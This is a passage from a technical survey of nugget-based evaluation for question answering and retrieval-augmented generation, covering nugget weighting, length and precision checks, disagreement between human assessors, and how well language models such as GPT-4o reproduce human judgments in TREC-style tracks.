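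The ratio of 4 to 2 to 1 is also a choice that can affect the ranking. A report that fully answers one Have to Know question ties with a report that fully answers two Good to Know questions. With points of 3, 2 and 1, the second report would win, and under a vital-only rule the first would. Pyramid weights avoid this arbitrary choice because they come from counting votes, but a vote count measures how many people think a fact is essential, which is not quite the same as how essential it is.

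DRAGUN uses the same points in a second task, in which systems propose ten questions that a careful reader should investigate. Each rubric question earns full credit if the closest proposed question is very similar to it, and half credit if the closest is only similar.

### When the most important fact is missing

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tests whether recall falls when an answer loses its most important fact. In one of its examples, the question is how many planets the solar system has. If every detail counts equally, an answer that lists all the planets but never gives the number can still score well, and so can a long answer that wrongly says there are nine.

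The researchers collected 6,733 queries and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. The model then made two altered versions of every answer, one that removed the most important information and one that falsified it. The researchers scored all three versions in two ways, once weighting all nuggets equally and once counting only the vital ones. The table shows average recall in percent. Single-answer queries ask for one particular fact, while open-ended ones ask for something like a biography.

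| Queries | Version of the answer | All nuggets, equal weights | Vital nuggets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Original | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| Single-answer | Key fact removed | 19.1 | 27.5 |
| Single-answer | Key fact falsified | 23.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | Original | 24.4 | 40.9 |
| Open-ended | Key fact removed | 18.6 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended | Key fact falsified | 23.2 | 37.9 |

For single-answer queries, removing the key fact lowers vital-only recall by 25 points and equal-weight recall by 9. The gap is partly because vital-only recall starts higher, but the drops relative to the original score still differ clearly, at 48 and 31 percent. For open-ended queries, the relative drops are 27 and 24 percent, so the vital labels hardly help. Falsifying a fact lowers open-ended recall very little on either measure.

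Two features of the experiment probably make the labels look better than they are. GPT-4o both chose which fact to remove and decided which nuggets were vital, so these choices may match more closely than those of two different people would. The shortened answers also lost more than one fact. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the model deleted the whole opening sentence, which also described him as a medicine man and named his band.

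The difference between the two kinds of query makes sense, because the single-answer lists averaged only 3.1 vital nuggets out of 12.1 and the open-ended lists averaged 9.8 out of 24.2, so one missing fact mattered less in the open-ended lists. The researchers point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. They tried giving each nugget slightly less weight than the one ranked above it, but consider the assumption behind this too strong for most cases. They leave open where good weights should come from.

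### When equal weights are defensible

Equal weights make most sense when someone has already removed the unimportant facts. In RAGTIME, Lawrie and colleagues told assessors to look for both vital and okay nuggets when checking whether a request was feasible, but the final score counts every nugget equally. By then, an assessor had chosen about 16 nuggets that answer the reader's main questions, and dividing them into essential and optional ones would add another subjective judgment. Nobody had narrowed the much longer lists in the dry run this way, so with equal weights a report could get as much credit for minor details as for the main theories about Machu Picchu.

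They are also reasonable when a request has no natural order of importance, as with a general biography, or when only one person is available to do the labelling. The person who wrote the Prince Edward list changed one of two vital labels on a second reading, and weighting by such unstable labels may add more noise than information. The choice may matter little when ranking systems over many requests. Pradeep and colleagues found that an automatic version of the 2024 evaluation reproduced the human ranking about equally well with either score. On the lists that assessors had edited, the run-level tau was 0.887 for vital nuggets and 0.901 for all nuggets.

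Equal weights are hard to justify when a request has one central answer, when the list is long and unpruned, or when readers are meant to use the score to judge a particular report. They also don't fully remove judgments of importance, because an assessor who splits Reeve's accident into three nuggets triples its weight without labelling anything. Publishing both scores, as the RAG track's organisers did in 2024, takes no extra work once the labels exist, and a large gap between them shows that a system is collecting minor facts and missing the main ones, or the reverse.

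## Length and precision as checks on recall

Adding text to a report can raise its nugget recall but normally can't lower it. Voorhees pointed out in 2003 that a system returning the entire document collection would get perfect recall on every question. Evaluators therefore need a second measure that penalizes extra text.

Voorhees used length as a check on recall, on the grounds that readers would prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same content. She did not use nugget precision, the share of a response's facts that are on the assessor's list, because her assessors had found it unworkable to count all the facts in a response.

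### The length allowance

In the 2003 pilot, each matched nugget, vital or okay, gave a response an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. A response within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer one,

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length,

which simplifies to allowance divided by length. The final score combined precision and recall in an F score,

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

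where β sets how much more recall matters than precision.

The Christopher Reeve response had a recall of 2/3 and matched three nuggets, so its allowance was 300 characters. If it had been 400 characters long, its precision would have been 1 − 100/400, or 0.75. With β = 5, the value used in 2003, F would be 26 × 0.75 × 0.667 / (25 × 0.75 + 0.667), or 0.670. With β = 3, the value used from 2004, it would be 0.674, and with β = 1, which weights precision and recall equally, it would be 0.706.

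The three scores are close because precision and recall are close. They separate as the response gets longer:

| Length in characters | Precision | F, β = 5 | F, β = 3 | F, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or less | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.670 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.627 | 0.571 | 0.364 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.174 |

The real response has only about 170 characters, so it belongs in the top row. It could have added another 130 characters of any text without a penalty.

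With β = 5, a response ten times as long as its allowance loses less than a fifth of its score. The formula squares β, so recall has 25/26 of the weight, or 96 percent, compared with 90 percent when β = 3. If the Reeve response added the vital nugget it missed, along with a lot of filler, the longer version would score higher with β = 5 as long as its total length stayed below 5,400 characters. The limit would be 2,200 characters with β = 3 and 600 with β = 1.

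Voorhees called the value of 5 arbitrary. It reflected the importance the pilot had given to content and the crudeness of length as a stand-in for precision. Lin and Demner-Fushman report that TREC lowered it to 3 because 5 was later found to favour recall too heavily.

The pilot gives some evidence for a high weight, however. Before anyone listed nuggets, the assessors gave each response overall marks for content and organisation. They rated systems F and A highest and C and H lowest. F and A were wordy, averaging 936 and 1,121 characters per response, while C averaged 85 and H only 34. The ranking with β = 5 also put F and A at the top and C and H at the bottom. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, the terse system G rose from fourth place to first, and system B, which had the longest responses, fell from sixth to last, below C and H. This check is partly circular, because content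 also had much more weight than organisation in the overall marks.

In 2005, a person at the University of Maryland wrote answers to TREC's final "anything else of interest" questions, and the assessors scored them with the systems' responses. According to Voorhees and Dang, in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, the person's average F(β=3) score was 0.299, against 0.248 for the best system. The person's answers were shorter than those of the best systems, and their precision averaged 0.482, but their recall averaged only 0.296. Because β = 3 weights recall more heavily than precision, the shorter answers raised the score only slightly. Voorhees and Dang also suggest that people differ in what they find interesting, and note that the person sometimes repeated information from earlier questions, which received no credit.

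### Fixed length limits

Recent evaluations give every system the same length limit instead of an allowance that depends on how many nuggets it matches. Upadhyay and colleagues capped answers in the 2025 RAG track at 400 words. NeuCLIR limited reports to 2,000 characters, and RAGTIME used limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters.

RAGTIME's organisers cut each report off at the length limit before scoring it. Lawrie and colleagues write that most runs exceeded the limit, but in their table only four of the 13 teams averaged more than the 2,000 characters allowed for short reports. North Carolina State University's team averaged 2,947, so its reports lost at least 947 characters on average. A system that puts an important fact in the conclusion of an overlong report may get no credit for it.

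A fixed limit is simpler than an allowance and harder to exploit, since matching more nuggets does not increase the permitted length. But it doesn't reward brevity. A report that conveys eight nuggets in 1,000 characters gets the same recall as one that takes 2,000, and a system with room to spare can fill it with facts that might be on the list without lowering its score.

### Sentence support and F1

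A length limit controls only the amount of text, so evaluators also check its quality. RAGTIME uses sentence support, which avoids the counting problem because its denominator is the number of sentences.

Sentence support can't replace recall. Auto-ARGUE, the software version of ARGUE, gave one run by Democritus University of Thrace a sentence support of 0.971 on the short reports but a nugget coverage of 0.009. Almost all of the run's sentences were properly supported, but they hardly ever contained what the assessors wanted. The University of Amsterdam's run had the opposite problem, with a coverage of 0.374 and a support of 0.153.

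RAGTIME combines the two measures in F1, which is the F score with β = 1:

F1 = 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage).

The Thrace run has an F1 of 0.017 and the Amsterdam run 0.160, since a low value on either measure pulls F1 down. F1 weights the two measures equally, but raising the lower one increases it more than raising the higher one by the same amount. For a run with a support of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.2, F1 is 0.29. Raising coverage by 0.1 increases F1 to 0.38, while raising support by 0.1 increases it only to 0.30. Most runs had much lower coverage than support, so they had more to gain from improving coverage.

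The F1 scores that Lawrie and colleagues publish for the human judgments look too low. The run extractive_rag had a coverage of 0.227 and a support of 0.550, which would give an F1 of 0.32, but the table has 0.145. Averaging F1 over requests can explain part of the gap. But F1 on a single request can't be lower than both coverage and support, and the published average is lower than both for every multilingual run. The figures would fit if the factor of 2 in the F1 formula had been left out. If so, the ranking would still be correct, but the human F1 scores could not be compared with Auto-ARGUE's, which don't have this problem.

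Some researchers report the measures separately instead. *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, a 2026 paper on choosing source passages for long answers, reports the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully conveys and the share of its factual sentences that the cited documents support. It also reports a "transfer rate", the share of nuggets in the retrieved passages that reach the answer. Recall alone can't distinguish a writing failure from a search failure, but a low transfer rate with good passages means that the writing step lost the facts.

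### A true fact that is not on the list

These checks differ in how they treat a true, well-cited fact that is not on the nugget list. Suppose a 400-character response about Reeve has four sentences. Three convey one nugget each, with good citations, and the fourth cites an article that does not support it. The system then adds a 100-character sentence, with a good citation, about Reeve's role in a television remake of *Rear Window*.

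| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length-based precision (2003) | 300/400 = 0.75 | 300/500 = 0.60 |
| ARGUE's sentence precision | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Sentence support | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The 2003 rule penalizes the new sentence as padding, but the final score falls only from 0.670 to 0.664 with β = 5, and it would not fall at all if the response were still within its length allowance. ARGUE ignores the sentence, as Mayfield and colleagues intended. Sentence support rewards it, as it would any properly cited sentence, relevant or not.

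The 2003 rule is the only one of the three that protects the reader's time, but it treats useful, irrelevant and false extra facts alike. ARGUE and sentence support penalise false facts and rely on the length limit to discourage irrelevant ones.

### Short and long reports in RAGTIME

RAGTIME's organisers issued every request in the main task twice, once with each limit, and scored both sets of reports with Auto-ARGUE, using human-written nuggets. The table shows five of the runs. The lengths are team averages before truncation.

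| Run | Average length, short and long | Coverage, short | Coverage, long | Support, short | Support, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genaius-question | 1,735 and 6,311 | 0.478 | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 1,977 and 6,244 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.660 | 0.805 |
| IDACCS_extract_4.1_combined | 2,344 and 11,663 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.646 | 0.563 |
| WueRAG_2025_08_22 | 1,201 and 1,173 | 0.365 | 0.384 | 0.797 | 0.844 |
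| extractive_rag | 1,319 and 1,319 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Runs that produced longer reports under the higher limit covered more nuggets, while coverage for the others stayed about the same. The organisers' own run, extractive_rag, produced reports of the same average length under both limits, and its coverage was 0.498 both times. Its F1 also stayed at 0.562, but its rank fell from second among the short reports to 29th among the long ones because competing runs produced longer reports.

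Coverage grew much more slowly than length. The short lists average 16 nuggets, so genaius-question conveyed roughly 7.6 of them in its short reports and 10.3 in its long ones. Its team averaged 9 sentences in the short reports and 31 in the long ones, so about 22 extra sentences added fewer than three nuggets. However, the nuggets were the same at both lengths, so a long report gets no credit for useful detail beyond those 16 or so facts. Coverage may therefore understate the extra sentences' value to readers.

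Lawrie and colleagues conclude that systems are more likely to invent information as reports get longer. The table gives only mixed evidence for this, since sentence support fell for the IDACCS run but rose for genaius-question and hltime-gpt5.searcher.

The organisers then compared the ranking of runs on short reports with the ranking on long ones. Kendall's tau was 0.583 for nugget coverage, 0.600 for F1 and 0.849 for sentence support. Changing the length limit therefore reversed about one pair of runs in five on coverage, but only one in 13 on support. Support is probably more stable because it is a share of what the system wrote, so it depends less on the limit.

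Lawrie and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement could be noise in Auto-ARGUE, because its rankings of the short reports differ from the human rankings by a similar amount. Noise can't explain all of it, since extractive_rag dropped 27 places with an unchanged score. The assessors also gave the same run's short reports less than half the coverage Auto-ARGUE gave them, so its coverage figures are better for comparing lengths than for measuring how complete the reports are.

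### Why recall needs equal lengths

If one system writes 2,000 characters and another writes 10,000, the second may have higher recall only because it wrote more. To find out which system chooses facts better, an evaluator has to compare them at the same length. A shared limit is a rough way to do this, because systems may stop well short of it. Among the short reports, for example, Central South University's team averaged 1,160 characters and Johns Hopkins University's HLTCOE team averaged 1,856.

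Recall figures from different evaluations are even harder to compare. A 400-word answer in the RAG track is usually longer than a 2,000-character report in RAGTIME, and the nugget lists differ too. Nugget density, or nuggets per sentence, helps show whether a gain in recall came from better selection or from more text. On the rough figures above, density for genaius-question fell from about 0.8 in the short reports to 0.3 in the long ones. But density alone favours very short reports, since a single sentence with one nugget scores 1. A fair comparison needs both recall and density, or recall for each system at several lengths.

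### Checking every claim in the answer

Language models can now attempt the count that Voorhees's assessors gave up on. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, which uses a language model to break an answer into short claims and checks each against a trusted source, such as a person's Wikipedia page. The score is the share of claims the source supports.

FActScore measures precision over claims, which differs from the nugget precision that Voorhees wanted. Her measure would have counted only facts on the assessor's list as correct, whereas FActScore counts any true claim. An answer to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" that consisted of 20 true statements about show jumping would have a FActScore of 1 and a nugget recall of 0. Nuggets come from the question and a pool of documents, so every answer is scored against the same list. FActScore takes its claims from the answer being scored,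 so it cannot measure what that answer left out.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* measured this blind spot with the same altered answers it used to test recall. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims, first over all claims and then over only those a model had labelled vital.

| Queries | Version of the answer | All claims (FActScore) | Vital claims only |
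|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Original | 82.6 | 72.8 |
| Single-answer | Key fact removed | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Single-answer | Key fact falsified | 76.6 | 48.7 |
| Open-ended | Original | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Open-ended | Key fact removed | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Open-ended | Key fact falsified | 78.8 | 75.4 |

Removing a key fact from a report lowers nugget recall but hardly changes claim precision, because the remaining claims are as true as before. Precision is better at catching a false key fact, especially when it counts only vital claims.

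Length affects claim precision too. One false claim among five gives a score of 0.80, but one among 25 gives 0.96, so a long answer can score well despite a serious mistake. In the single-answer experiment, the falsified answers scored only about 60 percent over their first few claims, and the average rose as later claims were added. A length limit therefore makes both precision and recall easier to compare.

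Miriam Wanner and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores like FActScore also depend on how the software splits the text into claims. CORE, published in 2025, addresses part of this problem by keeping only claims that are informative and do not repeat one another. VeriScore (2024) checks only claims that can be verified.

Other successors have added some form of recall. SAFE, from 2024, sets a number of supported facts, *K*, at which an answer reaches full recall. This rewards length up to a point and ignores which facts matter. With *K* = 10, an answer with ten supported facts about Reeve's films would reach full recall without mentioning his accident. VeriFact, from 2025, compares answers with a set of reference facts, which is close to a nugget list. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* evaluates answers based on video, and its measures include InfoF1, whose recall part counts reference claims much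 as ARGUE counts answered nugget questions.

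## How much scores vary between human assessors

Two assessors who score the same report separately will rarely give it the same score. They may list different facts, or list the same fact but disagree about whether a vague sentence conveys it. Chance also affects comparisons between whole systems, because a system that does well on one set of 50 requests might do worse on another.

Only some of this variation is error. If nuggets are opinions, two different lists can both be right. Dang and Lin contrast this view with research on tasks such as parsing sentences, where researchers write elaborate guidelines to make annotators agree because software rather than people will use the results. But an assessor who credits a statement in one report and rejects the identical statement in another has made a mistake. Variation from the choice of requests is sampling variation, like that from choosing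 people for an opinion poll.

Three tests from NIST's question-answering evaluations help to estimate these effects.

| Test | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 pilot | The assessor, and therefore both the list and the matching | The questions and the responses |
| Identical answers in 2004 | Only the matching, by one assessor | The question, the list and the answer |
| Comparison of two sets of questions | The questions, along with their lists and matching | The runs |

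### Two assessors in the 2003 pilot

For each of the pilot's 25 questions, the question's author and a second assessor separately wrote a nugget list, chose the vital nuggets and marked all eight runs. The table shows the average F scores.

| System | Question's author | Second assessor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.688 | 0.757 | 0.069 |
| A | 0.606 | 0.687 | 0.081 |
| D | 0.568 | 0.669 | 0.101 |
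| G | 0.562 | 0.671 | 0.109 |
| E | 0.555 | 0.657 | 0.102 |
| B | 0.467 | 0.522 | 0.055 |
| C | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.035 |
| H | 0.330 | 0.365 | 0.035 |

Only D and G, which were nearly tied, changed places, and Voorhees notes that the gaps between systems stayed roughly the same size. Scores from different assessors are still not interchangeable. Comparing E's score from the second assessor (0.657) with A's score from the author (0.606) would suggest that E was better, although both assessors scored A higher.

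The nugget lists seem to have made the assessors more consistent. The authors' earlier overall marks for content and organisation ranked the systems F, A, D, E, B, G, C, H, and the second assessors' marks ranked them F, A, E, G, D, B, H, C. These rankings disagree on four of the 28 pairs of systems, for a tau of 0.71, compared with one pair and 0.93 for the nugget scores. Voorhees attributes much of the variation in the overall marks to organisation, which the assessors interpreted differently, for example by giving different default marks to a one-entry response.

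However, the pilot was an easy test because its systems ranged from very terse to very wordy, which made most pairs simple to rank. Even though Lin and Demner-Fushman changed only the vital labels for the TREC 2003 runs, the resulting rankings agreed less than the pilot's.

The pilot also does not show how much of the difference came from the lists and how much from the matching. To separate them, each assessor would have to mark the responses against both lists. If the scores changed mainly with the list, the assessors disagreed about what mattered, whereas if they changed mainly with the marker, the disagreement was about what the responses conveyed.

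Dang and Lin considered having several assessors write separate nugget lists for the 2006 evaluation but decided it would take too much work. Besides the extra writing, someone would have had to align the lists, deciding, for instance, whether one person's broad nugget covered two of another's narrow ones. Merging lists or measuring their overlap requires this alignment, but checking whether separate lists rank systems in the same order, as the pilot did, does not.

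### Identical answers with different scores

In 2004, teams submitted 13 pairs of runs with identical answers to the final "anything else of interest" questions. For each question, NIST had one assessor judge every run's answer against a single nugget list before moving on to the next. Any difference in score within a pair therefore came from inconsistent matching.

Four pairs received identical scores on all 64 questions. Voorhees lists the differences for the other nine:

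| Questions scored differently | Difference between the average scores |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.003 |

Over all 13 pairs, the assessors gave identical answers different scores in 47 of 832 cases, or about 6 percent. Some of the agreement may be trivial, because assessors can't disagree about empty answers, and at least one run in the track scored zero on these questions.

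The average scores hardly changed, and in the pair with ten differences the errors cancelled out completely. Scores for individual answers changed much more. In the last row, the averages over 64 questions differed by 0.003 because of one question, so the two scores for that answer must have differed by about 0.2. Differences this large are typical when a list has few vital nuggets.

Scores varied less for list questions, such as the one about the Hale-Bopp comet. Across 15 pairs of identical lists, average scores differed by at most 0.006, half the largest difference for nugget questions. Deciding whether a country is on a list takes less interpretation than deciding whether a passage conveys a fact.

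NIST knowingly left these discrepancies in the results. Voorhees explains that correcting them would hide the natural error rate and favour teams that had submitted identical answers, since nobody could correct the same kind of error for other teams.

This test gives a lower limit on the variation in matching, because the same person wrote the list and marked both copies, probably within a short time. A second assessor, working from brief entries such as "accident", would presumably disagree more often. Even so, a gap of 0.012 between two runs in 2004 was no larger than the gap an assessor could produce between a run and its copy.

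### How many requests a comparison needs

TREC 2003 was the first large-scale evaluation of definition questions and used 50 of them. Voorhees reports that two runs had to differ by 0.1 in score to conclude with 95 percent confidence that one was better. Relatively few of the submitted runs were that far apart.

The remedy was to ask more questions. The 2004 test had 65 series of questions, each ending with a nugget question. That was 15 more nugget questions than in 2003, although the test still had to include short factual and list questions.

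Voorhees (2005), in *Using Question Series To Evaluate Question Answering System Effectiveness*, then estimated how reliable the new design was. Voorhees drew two non-overlapping sets of series at random and checked, for every pair of runs, whether the two sets agreed on which run was better. After 50 repetitions, the share of disagreements gave an error rate for each size of gap between runs. The 64 scored series allowed two separate sets of at most 32, so Voorhees fitted curves to the results and extended them to estimate error rates for larger tests.

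For score gaps of at least 0.05, 47 series were needed to keep the error rate at or below 5 percent. With 64 series, the error rate for gaps between 0.04 and 0.05 was still slightly above 5 percent. Of the 1,953 pairs of runs, 70 percent differed by 0.05 or more, so most comparisons were now informative. Some of the remaining pairs were practically the same system, submitted twice by one team with small changes.

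The required gap was half that of 2003, but it applies to the combined score for a series, so it doesn't mean that nugget scores had become twice as precise. The nugget question usually made up only a quarter of the combined score, with factual questions making up half and lists the other quarter.

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so for the nugget questions alone, the margin of 0.1 for 50 questions would fall only to roughly 0.1 × √(50/64), or 0.088, for 64. The best nugget scores of the top three teams in 2004 were 0.460, 0.404 and 0.376, which are too close together to separate with a margin of 0.088. Halving the margin from 0.1 to 0.05 would take about 200 questions.

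Recent evaluations score even fewer requests. If their scores varied as much as the 2003 scores, the margin for the 22 requests in the 2025 RAG track would be about 0.15. The real margin may be smaller, because longer nugget lists make each score depend less on any one fact. But the 2003 figures are no basis for trusting a difference of 0.01 or 0.02.

Organisers could also spend their budget on second opinions, but for ranking systems, additional requests are usually the better investment. Let *R* be the variance, from request to request, of the gap between two runs, and let *A* be the variance that an assessor's judgments add to it. If *k* assessors separately judge each of *n* requests, then

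variance of the average gap = (*R* + *A*/*k*) / *n*.

If the budget covers *B* judgings, so that *n* × *k* = *B*, the variance becomes (*kR* + *A*)/*B*, which is smallest when *k* is 1. With *R* = 0.04, *A* = 0.02 and a budget of 50, judging 50 requests once gives a standard error of 0.035, while judging 25 requests twice gives 0.045. A second assessor can reduce only the assessor's share of the error, whereas more requests reduce both shares. The calculation assumes that a new request takes no more work than a second opinion, but in practice it takes more, since somebody has to write the request and the systems have to answer it. Estimating *A* still requires second opinions on at least some requests.

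### Why rankings can be stable when single scores are not

The next table shows how assessors can agree about systems but disagree about individual reports. It gives invented scores from two assessors for reports by systems X and Y on four requests.

| Request | X, assessor 1 | Y, assessor 1 | X, assessor 2 | Y, assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
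| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.35** | **0.55** | **0.45** |

On requests 1 and 2, the assessors disagree about which system wrote the better report. One assessor gives X's report on request 2 a score of 0.3, and the other gives it 0.6. But both put X ahead by 0.10 on average.

One reason is that disagreements about single reports partly cancel out when scores are averaged. If each score has a random error of about 0.2, the average over four requests has an error of 0.2/√4, or 0.1, and the average over 64 requests has an error of 0.025. Assessor 2 is also more generous, but equally so to both systems, which raises both averages by 0.10 and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

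Averaging over requests does not remove an error that always favours the same system. If an assessor regularly overlooks paraphrases, a system that rewords its sources will be underscored relative to one that copies them, however many requests that assessor judges. Sharing the requests among several assessors helps, unless they all have the same habit.

A 2000 study by Voorhees had already found this pattern in document search by comparing different assessors' judgments on the same topics. In one collection, two assessors agreed on less than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. The system rankings based on different assessors' judgments still had an average tau of 0.938.

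The 2006 TREC data show the same contrast for nuggets, even though only the importance labels changed. Squaring Dang and Lin's correlations shows that the single-assessor and pooled scores share about 97 percent of their variation for whole runs and 76 percent for single questions. Both figures would presumably be lower if the nugget lists and the matching were also redone.

A team choosing between two systems can therefore rely on a clear difference over many requests, even if it doubts many of the individual marks. Someone checking whether one report is complete has no other requests to average over, but could have several assessors score it separately and average their scores to reduce the effect of random disagreement.

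### Long reports since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2003 pilot with the long, cited reports of 2024 to 2026, although a small study could easily have been missed. Repeating it would mean having two people separately write nuggets for the same request, or separately match one list to the same reports. Recent studies mostly compare people with software. Pradeep and colleagues compare human nugget lists and matches with a language model's, and Upadhyay and colleagues describe the agreement analysis of the 2025 RAG track as a comparison of system labels with human judgments.

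The DRAGUN track's design came closest, because three assessors separately wrote a rubric for each news article before one of them merged the three. Scoring the reports with each original rubric would show how far the ranking depends on who wrote the questions. This would take little work by the field's standards, since the laborious research is already done.

The evidence on matching also applies poorly to today's reports. Systems in 2003 and 2004 mostly copied fragments of news articles, whereas language models paraphrase, hedge and spread a fact over several sentences, which leaves assessors more room to disagree. But assessors now write fuller nuggets, which should make it easier for two people to mark them the same way. It's hard to guess which effect is larger.

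Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, expects human inconsistency to remain a problem. Even trained experts tire, contradict themselves and miss details. Dietz also cites Shreya Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which people refine their standards while marking. Drift could affect a ranking if an assessor always marked the same system last, when their standards had changed most.

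Experts also write nuggets in different styles, so two people with the same fact in mind can produce nuggets that match different reports. A nugget with very specific wording may match nothing, while a very general one matches every good system and can't separate them. Dietz's prototype tool is meant to reduce this variation. An expert reads system outputs in random order, with the system names hidden, and highlights or notes what matters. A language model turns the note into a full question, which the expert can edit. In one example, a note about a rise in crime due to the popularity of avocados becomes a question about Mexico, demand for avocados and crime. The tool then shows which outputs the question would match, so the expert can reword it before adopting it.

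Dietz gives no figures for how much the tool improves agreement between experts. It should mainly reduce differences in wording and matching, because experts still choose the facts. Reading the same outputs might also make two experts' lists more alike, but both lists could then miss the same facts, as happened in 2003 when assessors built their lists from pooled answers.

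## Using language models in place of assessors

Human judging takes so long that recent evaluations have scored only a fraction of their requests. In the 2024 RAG track, an assessor needed about two and a half hours to write a nugget list from scratch, and about an hour to edit one drafted by a language model. At those rates, lists for all 301 requests would have taken roughly 750 hours to write or 300 hours to edit, not counting the time to match them to answers.

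A language model can write the nugget list, match it to the reports, or do both. Researchers test these models mainly by checking whether they rank systems in the same order as people do. Kendall's tau between the two rankings has mostly ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. For single runs, the automatic score has ranged from a sixth of the human score to several times the human score.

### How AutoNuggetizer works

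Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer for the 2024 RAG track. It hands the two steps of Voorhees's procedure, listing and matching, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fully automatic version works like this:

1. A separate program called UMBRELA has a language model grade how relevant each pooled passage is to the request. AutoNuggetizer uses every passage with at least the grade "related".
2. GPT-4o builds the list in several rounds. It starts with an empty list, reads some passages and returns an updated list, which it revises again after the next passages. The prompt asks for at most 30 short nuggets in decreasing order of importance.
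3. GPT-4o labels the nuggets vital or okay, at most ten at a time. The software sorts the list by importance and keeps the first 20 nuggets. This usually cuts a few okay nuggets, and sometimes vital ones when there are more than 20.
4. To score an answer, GPT-4o receives the request, the answer and up to ten nuggets, and grades each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported.

A typical list has 18 or 19 nuggets, so each answer takes two matching calls. The track's 146 runs on 301 requests would need about 88,000 calls, which is feasible for software but not for assessors.

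The list is limited to 30 nuggets. Once it is full, the model has to drop or merge nuggets to add a new one, so a fact from an early passage can be missing from the final list. The model also decides which facts are vital or interesting, whereas in ARGUE the person who wrote the request decides this.

### The 2024 test

NIST's assessors judged 45 runs on 56 requests. For 36 requests they edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets, and for the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves. They matched the nuggets to the answers without seeing the model's grades. Pradeep and colleagues then scored the same runs with the fully automatic version and compared the rankings.

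| How people produced the nuggets | Requests | Tau, vital nuggets | Tau, all nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the model's drafts | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited the model's drafts, smaller sample | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Wrote them from scratch | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

A Kendall's tau of 0.887 means that the rankings from the model and the assessors differ on the order of roughly 56 of the 990 pairs of runs, and a tau of 0.727 means that they differ on 135.

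Having fewer requests explains part of the drop, as the middle row shows. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from anchoring, where an assessor who starts from a model's list ends up with a similar one. The automatic score would then agree with the assessor's partly because both draw on the model's ideas. If they are right, 0.727 is the fairer estimate of how well the automatic version reproduces an independent human evaluation. However, the 20 requests with handwritten lists were a different set, so some of the gap could be chance.

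Agreement on single requests was much weaker. For the edited lists, the average tau per request was 0.490 on vital nuggets, so the model and the assessor ordered about three in four pairs of answers the same way. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic score is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

They also tested a hybrid in which people supplied the edited nuggets and GPT-4o only did the matching. The average tau per request rose from 0.490 to 0.662, which means that about five in six pairs of answers were ranked in the same order. The gain suggests that much of the disagreement about single answers comes from which facts are on the list. The hybrid also helps evaluators' budgets, because a person writes the list once per request, while the matching has to be repeated for every answer.

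### Strict in one year, lenient in the next

In the hybrid test, people and the model grade the same nuggets in the same answers. The table gives the percentage of judgments with each grade.

| Grade | People, edited nuggets | GPT-4o, edited nuggets | People, handwritten nuggets | GPT-4o, handwritten nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 35.6 | 27.2 | 33.6 | 24.6 |
| Partial support | 6.6 | 18.7 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
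| No support | 57.9 | 54.1 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

GPT-4o used "partial support" about three times as often as the assessors did on the edited lists, and five times as often on the handwritten ones. On the edited lists, GPT-4o and the assessors both gave full support in 23.8 percent of cases, which was two thirds of the assessors' full matches and seven eighths of GPT-4o's. Using GPT-4o's labels therefore lowers the scores under strict scoring.

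Pradeep and colleagues describe the model as stricter than the assessors, but warn that another model or prompt might behave differently. They also point out that nobody knows how much two assessors would differ on the same nuggets, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement between the model and the assessors is due to the model.

The bias reversed in the 2025 RAG track, where a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the automatic matching. Upadhyay and colleagues list 20 runs that both the assessors and GPT-4.1 matched against the same edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 gave all 20 a higher strict vital score than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 against 0.25. One run from North Carolina State University scored 0.50 with GPT-4.1 and 0.37 with the assessors.

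The rankings still agreed fairly well. On the published scores, which have only two meaningful decimals, they order 14 of the 190 pairs of runs differently, for a tau of about 0.84. If models also write the nuggets, working from passages that people judged relevant, the number rises to 19 and tau falls to about 0.78. Upadhyay and colleagues also find that automating only the matching gives the closest agreement on the strict vital score. For sub-narrative coverage, however, automating the matching made the ranking of runs agree slightly less well with the human one than automating the nugget writing did.

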